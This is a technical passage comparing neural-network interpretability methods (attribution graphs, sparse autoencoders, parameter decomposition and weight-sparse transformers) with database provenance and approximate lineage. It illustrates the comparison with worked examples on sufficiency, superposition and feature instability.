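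If the result has to stay at 9.5 or above, it can lose at most 0.5, so only one small term can be removed and every minimal set has eleven of the twelve terms. There are ten equally good minimal sets, one for each small term that could be left out. No small term is a cause on its own, but any two together are a cause.

The example also shows what a fraction can and cannot establish. With the threshold of 6, an explanation that covers 70% of the sum is sufficient. With the threshold of 9.5, adding eight of the small terms to 4 and 3 covers 94% of the sum and is still not sufficient. A completeness score of 0.94 would likewise not settle whether the remaining 6% could change the output, because that depends on how close the alternatives are. (Influence is a further step removed, because it uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count.)

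### Sums and long lineages in databases

Databases also add up long columns of numbers, and database researchers have dealt with the problem in two ways. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, keep the whole sum but leave it unevaluated. Each value is paired with the annotation of the row that it came from:

t1⊗4 + t2⊗3 + t3⊗0.3 + … + t12⊗0.3.

The symbol ⊗ attaches an annotation to a value. Setting t2 to 0 deletes its row, and the expression then evaluates to 7. One expression with twelve terms can therefore give the result for any of the 4,096 possible combinations of deletions.

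If a later step of the query tests the sum, for example by checking whether it equals a given number, the result depends on which rows are present. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison itself as a symbol in the annotation, to be evaluated later. Annotating neurons would require something similar, because each neuron compares a sum with a threshold and passes the result to other sums. After a few layers, the expression would still be exact, but its nested comparisons would make it unreadable.

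In *Approximate Lineage for Probabilistic Databases*, Ré and Suciu (2008) give up exactness instead. They study databases in which each row is present with a known probability, and the lineage of a result is a logical formula that lists all its derivations. In a public database about genes, they often found 10 megabytes of lineage for a single result. They replace the formula with a much shorter one and bound the error.

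Suppose each flight on the Rome route runs with probability 0.9 and each flight on the Vienna route with probability 0.1, all independently. The full formula is "(f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4)", and a short version keeps only the Rome route, "f1 and f2". The short version is wrong only if the Rome route is closed and the Vienna route is open, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.01, or about 0.2%. Ré and Suciu call such an approximation sufficient lineage, because whenever the short formula is true, the full one is true as well. They also propose a second kind, based on polynomials, which can be shorter still but lacks this guarantee.

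Approximate lineage and attribution graphs both leave out small contributions and come with a number for what is missing, but that number has a much clearer meaning in the database. There, an error of 0.2% is the probability that the short explanation gives the wrong answer when rows may be present or absent. A completeness score of 0.8 does not mean that the graph predicts the model correctly in 80% of cases, or under 80% of interventions. A comparable guarantee for a network would require stating how its inputs or components vary and measuring how often the explanation holds, as the work on δ-sufficient sets does for classifiers.

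### Contributions that add up exactly

Some attribution methods leave no remainder. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input. The contribution of input i is

(actual value of i − baseline value of i) × (average slope of the output with respect to i along the line).

The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called additive completeness. This holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the input's slope times the distance it moved. For the twelve-term sum with a baseline of zero, the contributions are the terms themselves, which total exactly 10.

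Additive completeness does not show which contributions suffice. Chen and colleagues define an AND gate as max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and an OR gate as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages each gate's slope with respect to each input along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The AND gate's slope is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, and the OR gate's is 1 and then 0, so each input gets a contribution of 0.5 in both gates. The contributions add up to the output of 1, but the AND gate needs both inputs to be 1, while either one is enough for the OR gate.

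Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP, which has a similar property inside the network. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant and splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. The equal split is a convention, however, so the attributions can add up perfectly even though the method's designers, not the network, determined the shares.

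### How much of a model one prediction needs

The twelve-term sum raises the empirical question of whether language models' outputs depend mostly on a few large contributions or on many small ones. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

An attribution graph represents the model as a graph in which each edge carries numbers from one step to the next. An edge might carry what a single attention head copies from one token to another, or what a block of neurons adds. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million edges for an input of 100 tokens.

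Their method, s-Trace, selects s of these edges. It starts from the final state of the last token and scores each incoming edge by the size of the numbers it carries, as a share of the total for all edges into the same node. It repeatedly adds the available edge with the highest score until it has s edges. Each edge it adds makes the edges leading into that edge's source available too. To test the selection, Kervadec and colleagues set all other edges to zero and compare the predicted probabilities with those of the full model.

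| Share of edges kept | What the selection recovers |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.01% | Very little |
| About 0.1% | The most likely next token |
| About 1% | The top 40% to 60% of the probability |
| Roughly ten times more | Higher shares of the probability |

In a graph of five million edges, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000. Beyond the top 10% of the probability, each step of equal size multiplies the number of edges by roughly the same factor. Matching the most likely token is a yes-or-no test with a margin, like the sum with a threshold of 6. Matching all the probabilities is closer to the sum with a threshold of 9.5, where nearly every small contribution counts.

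At the 0.1% level, about 80% of the selected edges come from early layers. As more edges are added, a growing share comes from attention heads in later layers. Predictions required more computation when the model was less certain, with an average correlation of 0.22, and less when the predicted word was common. A short explanation of an easy prediction is therefore weak evidence that hard predictions also have short explanations.

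Kervadec and colleagues call their selections an approximation. Large numbers need not be important, and a better search might find smaller subgraphs, so the figures are upper limits on the size needed. As with the circuit in GPT-2 small, each test uses only one replacement value, here zero. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a circuit needs at least 0.1% of the graph to be basically faithful.

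The 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues look far smaller than that, but the two studies tested different things. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the model's preference between two forms of a verb, and they set the other neurons to their average values and left attention intact. Kervadec and colleagues also removed attention connections, and they compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

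## Features that share neurons: tracing under superposition

In the twelve-term sum, each contribution was a separate number that we could remove without changing the others. Features inside a language model are rarely so separate. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up part of the others. This overlap is the basis of superposition, and the part picked up from other features is called interference.

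### Three features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One network had to compress five features into two dimensions, then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the networks people use may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks whose features do not interfere.

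Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse a smaller arrangement. Three features a, b and c have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The network stores the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read a, we take the dot product of this sum with a's direction, which gives

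reading of a = a − 0.5b − 0.5c.

| Features with value 1 | Readings of a, b and c | Readings after max(0, ·) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, max(0, ·) removes all the interference, so the readings are exact. With two, each reading is half what it should be. With all three, the directions cancel and the network stores the same point as when nothing is active, so no method can distinguish the two cases from that point.

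A better arrangement of the directions would not help much. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 1.5, which the 120° arrangement already reaches (six ordered pairs at 0.25 each).

### Does b belong in the provenance of a?

Research on superposition does not use the language of provenance, so the answer has to come from comparing definitions. When a and b are both 1, the reading of a is 0.5. If b drops to 0, the reading rises to 1, so b is part of the reading's provenance under the dependency definition of Cheney and colleagues. But the reading is supposed to report the value of a, which does not depend on b. In the flights table, adding the flight to Vienna does not change what the table records about the flight to Rome.

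The right answer depends on what we want to explain. If the next neuron uses the number 0.5, then b has affected everything that follows, and an account of the mechanism must include b. If we are instead explaining what the features mean, we would treat the missing 0.5 as noise.

A cut-off can sometimes remove the disagreement. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and a reading above 0.25 counts as "yes". All three answers are then correct unless all three features are active. When a and b are 1 and c is 0, changing b alone no longer changes the answer for a. But a = 1 is still not sufficient by itself, because b and c together could cancel it. The only minimal sufficient set is {a = 1, c = 0}, so the explanation now includes the absence of c instead of b.

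### What a threshold removes and what it lets through

In the pentagon, some of the interference is positive, and max(0, ·) does not remove it. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions about −0.81. If one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours each get a reading of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before applying max(0, ·) sets those two readings to 0, but it also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, and a feature with a true value of 0.3 gets a reading of 0.

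The threshold can also produce a false reading. Suppose two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1. Each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, both active features read 0 and the inactive one reads 0.31. Anyone tracing the output from there would find only the inactive feature.

Such mistakes add little to the average error if features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. If each is independently active 1% of the time, the readings are wrong only when both are active, or once in 10,000 inputs. The expected squared error is 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting 0 for the other would give an error of 0.01, fifty times as much. Training that minimises average error therefore favours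 sharing. But a provenance claim is about one output, and we cannot tell from a low average error whether that output is one of the exceptions.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise "and". Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute at most about 100,000 features. Storing the same number of features takes exponentially fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues add that the bound assumes a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and that it applies to a design that can carry out every task in the class. A network built for one specific task may need fewer neurons.

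Shi and colleagues also describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that shows how sharing neurons affects a circuit. Each neuron computes max(0, sum of its inputs − 1), like h1 in the flight network, but its inputs are a random selection instead of two particular ones. Averaging all the neurons connected to both x1 and x2 indicates whether both are active. Other active inputs can set off some of these neurons, but the error stays small if few inputs are active at once.

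When a network computes "and" for many pairs of inputs in superposition, no single neuron stands for "x1 and x2". Ablating one neuron slightly shifts the output values for many pairs but may not change any of the answers. A witness made of neurons would be a large group that overlaps with the groups for other pairs, so listing its members would do little to identify which "and" the network had computed.

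Errors can build up when one such layer feeds another. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues add layers to correct these errors, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage and can fit more features into the same width.

Training may not find these designs. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled only half of the features. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all of them. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every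 pair they tested. The meaningful unit here was the pattern across neurons, which a list of single neurons would have missed.

### Minimal relative to which dictionary?

So far we have known the directions of a, b and c. In a trained network, researchers must first infer the directions that serve as units of explanation, whereas a database's tuples are given. What counts as a minimal explanation therefore depends on which directions they infer.

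In the plane of three features, let a mean "red" and b mean "triangle". When both are 1, the network stores a single point, which lies exactly opposite c's direction. A dictionary (a list of directions with their meanings) that contains a, b and c explains this point with two entries. If the dictionary also contains the opposite of c, labelled "red triangle", one entry is enough. Both explanations are exact, and neither the point nor the network gives grounds for choosing between them.

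Databases have a version of this problem, since the size of a witness depends on the table's design. The route Paris–Rome–Athens has a witness of two tuples in a table of flights, but one tuple in a table of complete routes. However, the table's design is on record and the query runs only on that table, whereas researchers choose a network's feature dictionary afterwards.

The usual way to find features that share neurons is to train a sparse autoencoder. It resembles the transcoders behind attribution graphs, but it reconstructs the activations at one place in the network instead of predicting a block's output. Its units are called latents because it is an open question whether they match the network's own features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, which can favour latents that don't match those features.

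One such failure is splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two. Having many latents is therefore not evidence that there are many features.

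Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents both "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". An accurate dictionary would activate two latents for the word "short". But if the "short" latent also contains the "starts with S" direction, it can reconstruct the activation equally well alone, with a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors this solution. The latent labelled "starts with S" then stays at zero on "short", even though the word starts with S.

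Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B. On the word "short", setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the correct letter's lead over the others by more than 6 logits, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. These figures depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first letters. In a separate comparison, a dictionary design with nested sizes, called Matryoshka, cut the rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

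Absorption results from the preference for short explanations, so separating the directions better would not prevent it. The mathematical example from Chanin and colleagues uses two features at right angles, which do not interfere with each other. The same preference makes a minimal witness attractive. In a database, minimality only removes rows that the result does not need, but when the units have not yet been fixed, searching for a short list can change the units themselves.

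### Different runs, different units

If autoencoders found the network's own features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting values should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues report, found matches for 94% of the features in autoencoders with 3,072 latents. The number of latents may explain part of the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways.

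In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in either almost all of the other runs or almost none.

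The unstable latents, which almost never reappeared, mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable latents, because unstable ones are active less often, and this still did less damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Although the unstable latents differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. This suggests treating a whole subspace as the tuple where single directions are unstable. The explanation would then be more reproducible but less specific, like a citation to a table rather than to a row in it.

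Even stable latents may not be the smallest units. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. About four of its latents per direction accounted for 55% of the variance, so many of the original latents appear to be combinations of smaller units. This adds to the earlier problem that one small network can contain many working circuits, which arose even though the units, the neurons, were given.

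### Looking for units in the weights

One response is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. The weights do the computing, and they are the same for every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed to write them as a sum of components, scored on three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Minimality: on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the output.
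- Simplicity: each component spans as few layers, and as few independent directions within them, as possible.

Faithfulness here concerns the sum of the components, whereas for a circuit it is measured by comparing outputs. The sum resembles a database's guarantee that the rows make up the whole table. But many different sets of components have the same sum, so the other two criteria are needed to choose between them.

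*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs by using pieces that each read one direction and write one direction in a single layer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied it to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network predicts which pieces are important at each position in the text.

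Bushnaq and colleagues also made the test stricter. Any set of pieces that includes all the important ones must reproduce the output, whatever strength between 0 and 1 each unimportant piece has. In database terms, the important pieces must be sufficient across that range, and the test must be monotone, which training has to ensure here.

They use an extreme case to explain why the stricter test is needed. For each training text, one could invent a component that produces the right output and call it the only important one for that text. This lookup table would pass the minimality test perfectly with everything else switched off, though it has nothing to do with how the network works. It fails the stricter test because components invented for other texts interfere when they are partly switched on.

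The decomposition has 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 2% (205) are important at an average position. Its pieces also don't seem to split as capacity grows. Over an eightfold range of capacity, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues made transcoders for the same model eight times larger, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion.

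The accuracy is less impressive. With all the pieces added together, the prediction loss is 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The results meet the stricter test only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Pieces marked as unimportant can therefore wreck the output when their strengths are chosen carefully enough, so the important ones are not sufficient in the strong sense.

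### Training a network to have small circuits

Another response is to change the network so that its own neurons and weights are usable units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many features.

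They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below a target while fixing every activation outside the circuit at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same general prediction loss.

The smallest example closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a neuron or a channel that carries one number. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

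Gao and colleagues found that their circuits still did their tasks when everything else was replaced by averages, and that performance collapsed when the circuits were removed and the rest was left intact. Such a circuit therefore contains both a witness and a cause, though only for one replacement value, as with GPT-2 small. They say the circuits would not pass a stricter test that swaps in other values from real text. The search also left some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand.

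A correct prediction is better evidence of understanding. One circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The published account of the circuit is simplified and leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections.

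*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the weights remaining in these models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. This comes closest to restoring the units a database has, which exist before anyone asks for an explanation.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the model's circuits smaller but also makes it less capable. Increasing the total size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Some neurons still serve several purposes, especially in harder tasks.

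An explanation of a sparse model does not explain the ordinary model it might replace. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

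### Whether approximate units are good enough

Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason not to insist on exact units. An adversary can combine tiny leftovers from thousands of unused parts until the output changes. Requiring explanations to withstand this would rule out short ones that most people would accept. They suggest requiring an explanation to survive the ablations that researchers realistically want to perform. Paulo and Belrose similarly call autoencoder features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues support this view, since the units that changed from run to run had little effect.

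Unlike approximate lineage in databases, a dictionary of features has no stated probability of giving a wrong answer. A low average error is little evidence of accuracy on unusual inputs, where rare combinations of features interfere most. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single outputs into an account of the whole model.

The objection is much stronger against claims that a feature did not contribute to an output than against claims that it did. One can show that a feature contributed by changing it and watching the output, and an imperfect direction may be good enough for that. But a latent at zero is not enough to show that its feature did not contribute. On the word "short", the "starts with S" latent was at zero while the model was using the letter S. The stronger objection also applies to calling a set of features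 sufficient, because that is a claim that nothing outside the set contributed.
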